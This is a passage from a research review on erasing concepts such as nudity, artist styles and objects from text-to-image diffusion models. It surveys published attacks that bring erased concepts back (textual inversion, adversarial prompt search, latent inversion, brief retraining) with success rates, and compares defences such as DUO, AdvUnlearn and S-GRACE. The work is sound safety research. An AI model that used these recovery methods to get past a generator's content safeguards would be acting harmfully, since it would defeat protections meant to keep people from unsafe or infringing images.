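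Pham and colleagues also put embeddings found on the erased models into the original Stable Diffusion, without any further search. The embeddings for Van Gogh's style produced that style there too. They conclude that erasure had only remapped the concept to new embeddings. If the embeddings had worked by exploiting a flaw created by the erasure, they would probably have done nothing in the original model, which lacks that flaw. However, the two models share most of their weights, so an embedding that described the style using features both models represent should also transfer. The transfer test therefore helps rule out the flaw explanation, but addressing the other explanation requires the tests with film characters and digits.

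The embeddings could also be combined with ordinary words to place the concept in new scenes, about as well as in the original model, so they probably hadn't just stored the example pictures. The checks are good evidence that most of these models could still draw the erased concepts, but they don't show how much of each success rate came from the model and how much from the embedding.

### A guard that doesn't depend on the name

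Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion don't fit the input-filtering explanation well. Negative Prompt replaces the prompt-free prediction in the guidance formula with the prediction for the erased concept, so guidance pushes the picture away from the concept whatever the prompt contains. Safe Latent Diffusion is a more elaborate version that adjusts the push at each step according to how the prediction for the user's prompt compares with the one for the concept.

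Ordinary textual inversion failed against both Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion. Pham and colleagues then made the attack adaptive by searching for an embedding that would cancel out the guard's effect. This version succeeded 76.2% of the time against Negative Prompt and 79.5% against the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion. Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting was the hardest to get around of all the methods they tried, but it can completely change the content of a picture.

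So inversion also works against guards that aren't triggered by a particular name. Its success, like that of soft prompts, therefore doesn't show that a guard was keyed to the input. Prompts that a person might type give better evidence of input keying.

### Prompts that need no search

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods, including ESD and UCE, with 5,056 plain prompts. The prompts describe 79 common objects, with or without a size, colour and material. The objects fall into 11 categories, such as vehicles and food. In one test, the researchers erased a category by name, such as "vehicle", and then asked for its members, such as a car or a small red car.

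For seven of the 11 categories (Saha and colleagues count eight), the erased category still appeared in more than 80% of pictures under all six methods. For the other four, the rates were between 57% and 82%. The unmodified model's rates ranged from 86% to 97%, so the erasure made almost no difference for vehicles, animals and furniture. No one had to search for an unusual input. A developer who erases "vehicle" presumably wants to remove cars too, but the methods changed the model's response to the word while leaving it largely able to draw the things the word refers to.

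They found a smaller gap when they erased a single object and asked for variants of it. The object still appeared 23% to 35% of the time, depending on the erasure method and the model that checked the pictures, compared with about 92% before erasure. It came back more often when the prompt was less similar to the erased name. In one example, all the methods shown could suppress "a bird" but not "a red bird". Erasing a list of such variants helped, and erasing them one at a time worked better than erasing them all at once.

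The same tests show the equivalent of over-refusal. When asked for objects they were supposed to keep, the models drew them only 53% to 68% of the time, down from about 92%, and the losses were greatest for objects most similar to the erased one. Erasing "blue couch", for instance, also stopped the models from drawing blue chairs. When the researchers erased "bench" and asked for a wooden bench and a bird, some models drew a wooden bird. These errors match the hypothesis's third prediction, since a measure keyed to a name's encoding should also affect harmless prompts with similar encodings.

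Even an erased concept's name may get through if other words surround it. Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, used UCE to erase "golf ball" and then tried 50 longer prompts that all contained that phrase. A classifier found a golf ball in 88% of the pictures, compared with 0.2% in Pham and colleagues' test, which used the bare prompt "A photo of a golf ball". Koma and colleagues conclude that the erasure had largely failed, and they may have carried it out differently from Pham and colleagues. But a text encoder encodes the same word differently in different sentences, so an edit aimed at the bare name could miss it. Similarly, Kolton, Marzol and colleagues (2026), in *ReLAPSe*, list a 62% success rate for a UCE model with Van Gogh erased, before any attack, on prompts such as the title of one of his paintings followed by his name.

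### Searching for text

If these gaps aren't enough, an attacker can search for a better prompt. Koma and colleagues had a language model write readable prompts that avoided the concept's name, then revise them based on scores for the resulting pictures, with a limit of 100 pictures per search. This needs only black-box access. They tested it against ESD, UCE and three newer erasure methods, using the 200 prompts from a standard collection that were most likely to produce nudity.

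The search succeeded 97.8% of the time on average, compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk, an older search program that needs the model's weights. On Receler, an erasure method from 2024, success rose from 26% with the original prompts to 99% with the search, and for golf balls it rose from 0% to 92%.

Unmodified Stable Diffusion produced nudity for only 50% of the original prompts in a single try. The search did better on the erased models, but it had up to 100 tries. With ESD, the rate was already 46% before any search, so the erasure had barely worked on these prompts. When Koma and colleagues also required a picture to match the original request and look good, success fell to between 28% and 72%, depending on the method.

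When a description gets a model to draw an erased object, it's also unclear whether the model had kept the concept. A model that had lost the concept of a golf ball could still draw small white balls and dimpled surfaces, and a good enough description might get it to combine them. This is less likely for a style or a particular face, which is much harder to put into words. A short text prompt can also hold far less information than an optimised vector, so it is harder to argue that the prompt supplied the picture by itself.

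Beerens, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, used the weights of both the erased and the original model to search for token sequences, which did not have to make sense. For Van Gogh's style, the success rate rose from 3.4% to 64.0% on ESD and from 52.8% to 97.6% on UCE. They also searched for embeddings from many random starting points and found ones that restored the concept near every starting point. One or two overlooked synonyms would not explain this. The result is consistent with erasure covering only a small region around the concept's name, but also with neural networks being generally vulnerable to optimised inputs.

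Kolton and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write adversarial prompts. The reward was based on how much a prompt helped the erased model predict the noise in a picture of the concept, a measure close to the one used in textual inversion. The table gives the success rates of these prompts and of UnlearnDiffAtk for nudity. The AdvUnlearn method includes adversarial prompts in its training. ScissorHands, SalUn and EraseDiff retrain the model on example images of the concept as well as its name.

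| Erasure method | No search | UnlearnDiffAtk | Kolton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20.4% | 73.2% | 100% |
| UCE | 21.8% | 79.6% | 98.6% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.7% | 21.8% | 93.7% |
| ScissorHands | 0% | 6.3% | 62.7% |
| SalUn | 1.4% | 18.3% | 58.5% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 2.1% | 19.0% |

Beerens and colleagues found some of the same differences between methods, but with lower rates. Their search reached 39.2% on AdvUnlearn, 21.2% on ScissorHands and 2.4% on EraseDiff. The two studies' figures aren't directly comparable, because they used different classifiers and Kolton and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of several prompts worked. The choice of classifier affects the rates a great deal. Before any search, AdvUnlearn's rate for nudity was 38.4% in one study and 7.7% in the other.

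ScissorHands also resisted the search well on objects in Beerens and colleagues' tests, with success rates of 8.6% for churches and 2.0% for parachutes. EraseDiff was less consistent, and its rate for churches rose from 2.0% to 61.2%. A low rate may just mean that retraining damaged the model so badly that it can't draw churches at all, and success rates alone can't rule this out.

A failed search is weak evidence that a concept is gone from the model. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AdvUnlearn only about one time in five, which made AdvUnlearn look fairly secure. The newer search succeeded more than nine times in ten against the same weights, also using only text.

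## Is an erased concept gone or only harder to reach?

Searching for inputs that bring back an erased concept leaves this question open. If the search fails, it may have been too weak, and if it succeeds, the input it found may have supplied part of the picture. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds tests that keep the erased name in the prompt and change something else.

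A model with the concept of dogs erased usually responds to "image of a dog" with a coherent picture of something else. But an unmodified model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a string of random letters. So we can't tell from a picture without a dog whether the model has lost the ability to draw dogs or has only stopped connecting the prompt with them.

### Avoidance and destruction

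Lu and colleagues distinguish two ways in which erasure could work. "Guidance-based avoidance" steers the model away from the concept and may leave its knowledge of the concept intact. "Destruction-based removal" makes the model less likely to draw the concept at all, even without a prompt. Bayes' rule helps to separate the two:

$$p(x \mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $c$ is a prompt. The factor $p(x)$ is how likely the model is to draw the picture without a prompt, and $p(c \mid x)$ is how well the prompt fits the picture. In the guidance formula, the prompt-free prediction reflects $p(x)$, and the difference the prompt makes reflects $p(c \mid x)$. Destruction lowers $p(x)$ for pictures of the concept, while avoidance interferes with $p(c \mid x)$.

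Suppose that, without a prompt, a model draws a church 2% of the time, a castle 1% of the time and something else the other 97%. The word "church" fits a church five times as well as a castle and 10,000 times as well as anything else. Given the prompt "church", the model draws a church about 90% of the time and a castle about 9%. If avoidance makes the word fit every picture equally well, the model returns to its unprompted odds and draws a church 2% of the time. If destruction makes the model a thousand times less likely to draw a church unprompted but doesn't change how well the word fits each picture, the same prompt produces a castle about 94% of the time.

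Lu and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when they gradually increased the strength of several erasure methods. The methods they associate with destruction tended to produce one consistent substitute for the concept, while ESD produced more varied pictures. They warn that this pattern isn't a reliable test by itself, because avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

The input filtering that Pham and colleagues suspected is a narrow form of avoidance, and UCE comes close to such filtering. Safe Latent Diffusion is a much broader form because it steers away from the concept whatever the prompt contains.

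The two accounts lead to different predictions about the concept's own name. If the only weakness is that erasure missed other wordings, the name should stay blocked, because every method covers it. If the model has only learned to avoid the concept, changing something other than the prompt might let the name produce it again.

### Testing seven erasure methods

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten objects and three painting styles. Besides UCE and both versions of ESD, they included four that the previous section did not cover:

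- RECE makes edits like UCE's, but repeatedly looks for embeddings that still produce the concept and edits those as well.
- Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the concept becomes less likely.
- Task Vector trains the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the weights in the opposite direction.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and retrains the model against them.

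The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept under each test, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts. The figures come from the paper's May 2025 preprint.

| Method | By name | Textual inversion | Text search | Finishing a picture after 5 steps | Finishing a picture after 10 steps | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 42.7% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
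| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 37.8% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 36.5% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

Textual inversion was the strongest test overall, but the text search, UnlearnDiffAtk, recovered more from the gradient-ascent model (6.5%, compared with 0.6%).

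The completion test measures whether an erased model can continue a concept that is already partly drawn. The original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 steps, and the erased model runs the rest. With UCE, the concept returned in 42.7% of pictures after a five-step start and 62.1% after ten, compared with 78.0% when the original model ran all 50 steps. Since a UCE model behaves like the original with a slightly altered prompt, the test is much like having the original model finish a partly drawn church from a different description.

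The difference between coverage and ability is clearest in RECE. Its extra edits covered more inputs and cut the success rate of the text search to 7.2%, from 26.8% for UCE. They did much less to stop the model from finishing the concept, which still returned in 36.5% of pictures after a five-step start.

STEREO looked secure against both searches, with rates of 6.3% and 3.7%. After a five-step start from the original model, the concept returned in only 3.2% of pictures, but after a ten-step start it returned in 21.2%. The original model supplied some of the concept in those pictures, but the gradient-ascent model had the same ten-step start and produced a recognisable concept only 3.2% of the time, so the start alone did not determine the result. STEREO probably left more of the ability in place than the searches suggested.

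For the noise test, Lu and colleagues added extra random noise to the latent after each denoising step, which lets the picture drift away from the path set by erasure. Random noise contains no information about churches, so this test avoids the main objection to optimised embeddings. The concept returned in 27.7% of pictures for ESD-u and 30.7% for ESD-x. These rates are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried several noise levels and kept the picture that best matched the concept, but extra tries would not help a model that had lost the ability to draw the concept.

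The fourth kind of test, inpainting, hides part of a picture of the concept and has the model fill in the gap. The classifier's results are nearly useless here because it judged the whole picture, including the part the model hadn't drawn. Even the gradient-ascent model scored 61.7%, compared with 77.7% for the original. Lu and colleagues also used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to measure how closely the filled-in part matched the concept's name. The original scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, Task Vector 25.9 and STEREO 22.7. Task Vector had resisted textual inversion, but it could still fill in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. However, the visible part of the painting provides many clues, so a model could continue the brushstrokes even if it couldn't produce the style unaided.

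The conference version of the paper, published at NeurIPS 2025, adds a test in which a small classifier estimates whether a partly generated picture contains the concept and steers the picture towards it. Lu and colleagues report that this test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests. But the classifier has learned what the concept looks like, so it may supply some of what it appears to recover.

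Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance, which steers the model away from a concept without removing it. The evidence is good for UCE and ESD, because the concept came back under the original prompt, with no search for a new input. Wordings that the erasure missed therefore cannot fully explain why it came back.

A broader version of the coverage explanation could still account for some of these results. ESD trains on images that the model itself has partly generated, and fewer of these will contain the concept as erasure progresses. The model may therefore get little training in steering away from a church that is already visible. If so, erasure has gaps in the partly generated images it covers as well as in the prompts, and adding more phrasings to the training would not close the gaps in the images.

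### Starting from a picture instead of a prompt

Image editing gives users another way to influence a model without words. An editing program can run the denoising process backwards, turning a finished picture into the noisy latent from which the model would have drawn it. The model can then turn this inverted latent back into a picture, with or without changes. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2025) used inversion to show that some starting latents lead models to draw high-quality pictures of a concept that had been erased from them.

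In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared this route with text prompts and learned embeddings. They erased ten common categories, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ESD, UCE and Receler. Before erasure, an object detector found the concept in 96.1% of pictures made from ordinary prompts. The table shows how often the detector found the concept after erasure.

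| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with the concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial text prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding found on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding found on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Latent inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

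The embedding results fit the coverage explanation well. An embedding found on the original model probably lies close to the concept's usual encoding, where erasure is strongest. When Weng and colleagues added slight random noise to the example pictures before searching, the rate rose from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for UCE. They think the noise shifted the meaning of the embeddings, which would move them away from the encodings that erasure covers. The rate for Receler, which trains on adversarial prompts, hardly changed.

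The highest rates in the table, from latents inverted on the erased model, are the weakest evidence that the concept survived. When the same model runs the process backwards and then forwards with an empty prompt, the forward run approximately reverses the backward one. This might happen even for a picture of something the model had never learned, because the latent already holds most of the information about the picture. Weng and colleagues don't report a control with objects absent from the model's training data.

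Latents inverted on the original model are more informative about how each erasure works. With an empty prompt, the picture returns only if the erased model's prompt-free predictions still resemble the original's. UCE's rate of 95.2% suggests that it left these predictions, and so the $p(x)$ term in Bayes' rule, almost unchanged, as expected from a method that edits only the response to certain encodings. ESD's 57.3% suggests that it changed the predictions more, although a lower rate could also come from general changes to how the model draws.

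When Weng and colleagues combined a latent inverted on the erased model with the concept's name in these tests, the concept returned less often than with an empty prompt, but still more than half the time under all three methods. The name steered the model away from the concept, but the image information already in the latent often outweighed that effect.

Weng and colleagues also built a defence, IRECE, that acts partway through generation. It uses the model's attention to find the areas of the picture associated with the concept, replaces them with random noise and lets the model continue. For latents inverted on the erased model, this cut the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. The improvement suggests that checking the picture as it forms can catch what a guard on the prompt misses. But IRECE is an extra step during generation, so someone running the model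 on their own computer could leave it out.

### How quickly retraining brings a concept back

All of these tests leave the erased model's weights unchanged. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) instead briefly retrained erased models and checked whether the concept returned. They tested ten objects and five painting styles, using two kinds of retraining.

The first kind reverses ESD by training the model to move its response towards the concept when given the concept's name. After about 200 steps of this training, a classifier recognised the erased objects in 76.68% of pictures from the ESD models, up from 0.48%. The rate for the original model was 74.88%. For UCE, the average rose from 11.24% to 48.80% (the average of the paper's figures for the ten objects, though its text gives 59.03%).

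The second kind, DreamBooth, is a popular way to teach a model a particular subject, such as a user's own dog, from a few photographs. It restored the objects to 46.98% for ESD and 58.25% for UCE. Liu and Zhang timed both kinds of retraining for the cassette player on one high-end consumer graphics card. DreamBooth took about four minutes, and the reversed version of ESD took about six.

These times show that erasure offers little protection once someone can change the weights. They are less useful for deciding whether the concept survived, because retraining can teach the model a concept again as well as uncover one that remained. The clearest example is DreamBooth, which is designed to teach models new things. After DreamBooth, the ESD model's pictures in Caravaggio's style had a similarity score of 0.971, compared with 0.226 for the original model. The example pictures used for retraining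 must have contributed a good deal to that result.

The reversed version of ESD seems to avoid this problem because it needs only the concept's name, though it may also have relied on the original model. Liu and Zhang describe it as using signals from within the erased model, but their formula for the training target uses the symbol that elsewhere stands for the original model. An ESD model's own response to the name should also point away from the concept, so strengthening that response would be an odd way to restore it. If the original model did provide the targets, the erased model was being retrained on the concept, and a return to 76.68% would be weak evidence of what had survived.

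If a model relearns churches in a few minutes, that is still some evidence that it kept much of what it needs to draw them. Comparing it with a model trained without churches and given the same retraining would show how much. Retraining on unrelated pictures is another useful check, because it can revive erased concepts in some models, and those pictures are unlikely to have supplied the concepts.

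### The cost of deeper removal

In Lu and colleagues' tests, the methods that best resisted recovery of the erased concept also did the most damage to other concepts. After gradient ascent, textual inversion recovered the erased concept in only 0.6% of pictures, but the classifier recognised unrelated concepts 52.2% of the time. For UCE, the figures were 71.2% and 75.0%. With all four methods that kept accuracy on unrelated concepts above 70%, the erased concept returned in at least 31.8% of pictures under textual inversion and at least 32.5% after a five-step start.

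General damage could explain part of the resistance, since a model that draws everything badly will also fail to draw churches. It can't explain all of it, because the loss was concentrated on the erased concept. The gradient-ascent model still drew more than half of the unrelated concepts recognisably, while the erased concept appeared in at most 6.5% of pictures in any test other than inpainting.

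Methods also differ in how much they damage other concepts for a given degree of removal. Textual inversion recovered concepts erased by ESD-u less than half as often as those erased by ESD-x, yet ESD-u's accuracy on unrelated concepts was only 0.9 percentage points lower. Task Vector resisted textual inversion about as well as STEREO, and its accuracy on unrelated concepts was 7.6 points higher. The trade-off may therefore be partly due to crude methods. In *SDErasure*, Miao, Fang and colleagues similarly attribute the damage that erasure by retraining does to other concepts partly to methods that treat every concept the same way.

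Erasing one concept may unavoidably weaken others, because concepts share features. A model that can no longer produce anything like Van Gogh's brushwork will probably also get worse at Edvard Munch's. Lu and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether an ideal method should preserve Munch's style. A developer removing Van Gogh for copyright reasons would count its loss as damage, but one trying to remove all nudity might want related concepts removed too.

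## Does erasing from images instead of words hold up better?

Erasing the word "nudity" leaves many synonyms and indirect expressions, and no developer can list them all. But every successful prompt produces an unsafe picture, however it is worded. In *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*, Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) therefore trained on pictures instead of words. Their method, DUO, is the most direct test of keying an image generator's safety measure to its output.

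### Training on pairs of pictures

Training a model to avoid an unsafe picture doesn't isolate the unsafe part. If the picture shows an undressed woman in a forest, the model may also get worse at drawing women and forests. Park and colleagues therefore paired each unsafe picture with a safe version of the same scene. They had the model draw the unsafe picture, added noise until it was three-quarters of the way back to pure noise, and had the model denoise it again while steering it towards clothes and away from nudity. The rough layout survives, so the main difference within each pair is the nudity. They made 256 pairs, although 64 worked about as well.

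The loss compares the network in training, $\epsilon_\theta$, with the frozen original, $\epsilon_0$. For a noisy latent $z$ made by adding noise $\epsilon$ to a picture, the difference between their errors is

$$\Delta_\theta(z) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z)\|^2 - \|\epsilon - \epsilon_0(z)\|^2$$

This is positive if the new network predicts the noise worse than the original did, which roughly means that it has become less likely to draw that picture. Training then minimises

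$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\Big(-\beta\,\big[\Delta_\theta(z^+) - \Delta_\theta(z^-)\big]\Big) + \lambda\,\big\|\epsilon_0(z_T) - \epsilon_\theta(z_T)\big\|^2$$

- $z^+$ and $z^-$ are noisy versions of the safe and unsafe pictures in a pair.
- $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ controls how far the network moves from the original.
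- $z_T$ is pure noise, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the last term.

(Park and colleagues' printed formula has sign errors, so the first term here follows the version in Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*.)

The first term is a preference loss, which developers also use to train language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Suppose training lowers the error on the safe picture by 0.002 and raises it on the unsafe one by 0.008. With $\beta = 500$, the sigmoid's input is 5 and the loss is about 0.007, so further training changes the network little. With $\beta = 100$, the input is 1 and the loss is about 0.31, so training keeps changing the network. A smaller $\beta$ therefore allows more thorough removal but also more damage.

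The last term is a regulariser that limits that damage by keeping the network's prediction for pure noise unchanged. Pure noise contains no unsafe picture, so this term shouldn't protect the content that Park and colleagues want to remove. Without the term, a small $\beta$ made ordinary pictures unrecognisable.

This loss doesn't include a prompt. Park and colleagues also left the cross-attention layers untrained, so DUO can't change how those layers respond to a name, as UCE does. DUO is meant to make unsafe pictures less likely under any prompt, which in Lu and colleagues' terms is destroying the concept. Words still influence which pictures are used for training, because the model generated them from prompts.

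### How well DUO held up

Park and colleagues tested DUO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two kinds of adversarial text prompt and with embedding inversion. DUO blocked nearly 90% of attempts to generate nudity under all three attacks. They recommend $\beta = 500$ against attackers who have only text access and $\beta = 250$ against those who have the weights, so protecting a downloadable model sacrifices more of its original performance.

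Results on violence were weaker, which Park and colleagues attribute to the concept being more abstract and complex. They had to split it into blood, suffering, guns and horror, train on each separately and combine the results.

In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), Shin, Na and colleagues reran DUO at four settings, using 95 adversarial prompts for nudity and 150 prompts from a standard collection for violence. The table shows the share of pictures that a classifier judged safe and how similar the pictures were to the original model's (1 means identical).

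| $\beta$ | Nudity blocked | Similarity | Violence blocked | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7% | 0.54 | 60.7% | 0.32 |
| 500 | 92.6% | 0.70 | 75.3% | 0.63 |
| 1000 | 71.6% | 0.77 | 61.3% | 0.82 |
| 2000 | 44.2% | 0.80 | 18.7% | 0.92 |

Good protection against nudity therefore came with considerable changes to the pictures. Allowing even more change didn't always help, since DUO blocked less at $\beta = 250$ than at 500 for both concepts.

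The changes barely affected the overall quality of ordinary pictures. Park and colleagues measured quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs (lower is better). The score was 13.65 at $\beta = 500$, against 13.52 for the original model. They also tested whether the model could still draw red foods such as ketchup and strawberry jam, which share a colour with blood, after violence was erased. They report that DUO preserved them well compared with existing methods, but warn that it may affect harmless concepts that look very similar to the erased one.

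One figure in their results seems to contradict this. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, is 19.88 at $\beta = 500$, compared with 30.95 for the original model. This is almost certainly a misprint. The score is 30.84 at $\beta = 250$, which constrains changes to the model less, and they describe DUO's scores as comparable to those of other methods. A real drop to 19.88 would probably have made the FID much worse too. When Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) removed safeguards from their own training method in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, CLIP scores fell to between 16 and 19 and FID rose to at least 87.

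DUO produced completely corrupted pictures under embedding inversion, but safe pictures under adversarial text prompts. A corrupted picture counts as a successful defence because a detector finds no nudity in it. This is enough to block harmful content, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the concept.

Shin and colleagues found evidence that DUO leaves part of the concept of nudity in the model. They used inversion to find an embedding for nudity in each DUO model, then steered generation away from that embedding. At $\beta = 2000$, this raised the share of attacks blocked from 44.2% to 93.7%, while steering away from a list of words raised it only to 48.4%. An embedding found on a DUO model also produced nudity in the original Stable Diffusion. So the DUO models still contained usable information about nudity that the words no longer reached. The evidence is clearest at the weaker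 settings, where DUO had removed less.

An outside comparison was much less favourable to DUO. In *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that the text search UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 98.3% of the time against DUO and 73.7% against ESD. Park and colleagues had found that DUO offered a better trade-off than ESD under the same attack. Zhang, Lin and colleagues say they used each method's best published settings, but the erasure in their DUO model seems to have been weak. Before any attack, it had removed only 56.2% of the nudity detected on ordinary prompts, while ESD had removed 88.2%. They also report a 95.5% attack success rate against ScissorHands, while Kolton and colleagues found 6.3% with the same attack, which suggests that results depend heavily on how each team trains and tests a method.

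### Training against more prompts

A developer can also keep the measure on the input side but have it cover more prompts. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) reports that erasing a concept with varied prompts instead of a single keyword makes the model more resistant to recovery attacks. AdvUnlearn, from *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), goes further by searching for prompts that still produce the erased concept and training on those.

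AdvUnlearn alternates between attack and defence. The attack adds a vector to the front of the concept's prompt $c$ and adjusts it to find the version $c^*$ that best restores the original behaviour:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c'} \big\|\epsilon_\theta(z, c') - \epsilon_0(z, c)\big\|^2$$

The defence then applies ESD's training to $c^*$ in place of the concept's name. It also penalises changes in the model's responses to 243 ordinary prompts. The next attack targets the updated model, and the cycle repeats for 1,000 rounds.

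Without that penalty, adversarial training of the denoising network cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity from 73.24% to 43.48%, but raised FID from 18.18 to 26.48. Adding the penalty brought FID down to 19.88, but the attack's success rose to 64.79%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did much better by training only the text encoder, which held the attack's success to 21.13% with an FID of 19.34. The attack succeeded only 2% of the time on Van Gogh's style and 6% on churches.

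The best version of AdvUnlearn leaves the denoising network, which generates the image, unchanged. Anyone with the weights can put the original text encoder back and recover everything that was erased. A measure that covers enough of the input can therefore resist a strong search for adversarial prompts without removing the model's ability to generate the erased content.

That coverage has limits, since embedding inversion succeeded 39.44% of the time on nudity and 24% to 48% on four kinds of object. *TINA+* (2026) reports a 92.37% success rate for an attack that doesn't rely on text, and Kolton and colleagues' text search did about as well.

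Yin and colleagues think AdvUnlearn trains on the wrong prompts. They collected 200 prompts related to nudity and measured the distance between the centre of their encodings and the centre of the encodings of each method's adversarial training prompts. The distance was 108.3 for AdvUnlearn and 22.8 for their own method, S-GRACE. S-GRACE starts its search from related terms suggested by a language model and keeps the results close to the encoded concept. It then trains the text encoder to move these encodings away from the concept while leaving unrelated ones in place. The table shows how often each method's model still produced nudity.

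| Method | Ordinary prompts | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.0% | 75.0% | 26.1% | 80.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 7.8% | 19.7% | 16.9% | 21.1% |
| S-GRACE | 2.1% | 14.8% | 5.6% | 12.7% |

The last three columns show results for different methods of searching for adversarial text. S-GRACE did better than AdvUnlearn on all three, with only 32 adversarial training examples to AdvUnlearn's 1,000. Choosing the examples well evidently matters more than having many. When S-GRACE used 64 examples, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell only slightly further, to 12.0%.

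S-GRACE did worse on broader concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it 37.6% of the time on violence and 73.5% on illegal activity. Yet the training prompts for illegal activity were closer to the centre of the related prompts (17.8) than those for nudity, so being close to the centre evidently isn't enough to cover a concept that takes many forms. DUO also struggled with violence. Erasing from images doesn't avoid this problem, because a developer still has to decide which images should represent the concept.

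### Which approach works better?

The published tests don't settle whether erasing from images holds up better. Yin and colleagues tested AdvUnlearn but not DUO, while Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested DUO but not AdvUnlearn. Scores from separate papers are a poor substitute for a direct comparison. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, Shin and colleagues' best DUO model let through about 7% of attacks on nudity, which is between S-GRACE's 5.6% and AdvUnlearn's 16.9%. But Park and colleagues count four kinds of exposed body part as nudity, while Yin and colleagues count nine, including feet and bellies. Reported scores differ even for the same method and attack. Under UnlearnDiffAtk, *UnHype* (2026) lists AdvUnlearn at 3.40%, compared with 21.13% in the original paper.

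There is no good evidence that training on pictures protects against text attacks better than broad training on prompts. DUO may have an advantage under embedding inversion, where its stronger setting blocked nearly 90% of attempts and AdvUnlearn blocked about 61%. That would fit the hypothesis, because an inverted embedding can lie well outside the prompts that AdvUnlearn covered. But these figures also come from separate tests, and DUO got its result by producing corrupted pictures.

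The comparison with older methods that start from the concept's name is clearer. Patel and colleagues tested several methods on models that draw a picture in only a few steps. Using six sets of prompts that were not used in training, they counted how many fewer exposed body parts a detector found after erasure. The table also shows how much erasure changed harmless pictures, where 0 means no change. CePU, their own method, adapts preference training to these models.

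| Method | DreamShaper: fewer detections | DreamShaper: change | SD-Turbo: fewer detections | SD-Turbo: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 70.5% | 0.19 | 39.2% | 0.08 |
| ESD-u | 79.2% | 0.27 | 96.2% | 0.48 |
| Ablating Concepts | 95.1% | 0.34 | 27.7% | 0.34 |
| DUO | 90.4% | 0.05 | 88.8% | 0.08 |
| CePU | 95.8% | 0.08 | 99.3% | 0.08 |

Some name-based methods blocked more than DUO on one of the two models, but they changed harmless pictures much more. DUO and CePU worked well on both models and changed harmless pictures only a little. This is good evidence for training on paired pictures, although the test used ready-made prompts, which are an easier test than a search aimed at the defended model.

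Patel and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for ignoring the prompt, because their preference loss gives the network the unwanted prompt while comparing the two pictures. The training signal therefore depends on both the prompt and the picture. The advantage may come largely from the safe picture, which shows the network what to keep.

Erasing a concept with paired pictures can still damage other concepts. When Patel and colleagues used DUO to remove Angelina Jolie's face from one DreamShaper model, a detector no longer recognised her in any picture, but its accuracy on other celebrities fell from 68.0% to 26.2%. UCE caused the same drop, while CePU did better, with 55.1% accuracy on other celebrities. A measure trained on pictures can misfire on similar faces, much as one keyed to wording misfires on similarly worded requests.

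For objects, it's also unclear what the safe picture should show, because a church has no obvious counterpart in the way that an undressed person has a clothed one. Patel and colleagues dropped the safe half of the preference loss for objects and relied on a separate term to preserve other concepts. Their version completely removed ten kinds of object when prompts named them, while accuracy on the others fell only from 62.2% to 60.9%.

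### Checking the finished picture

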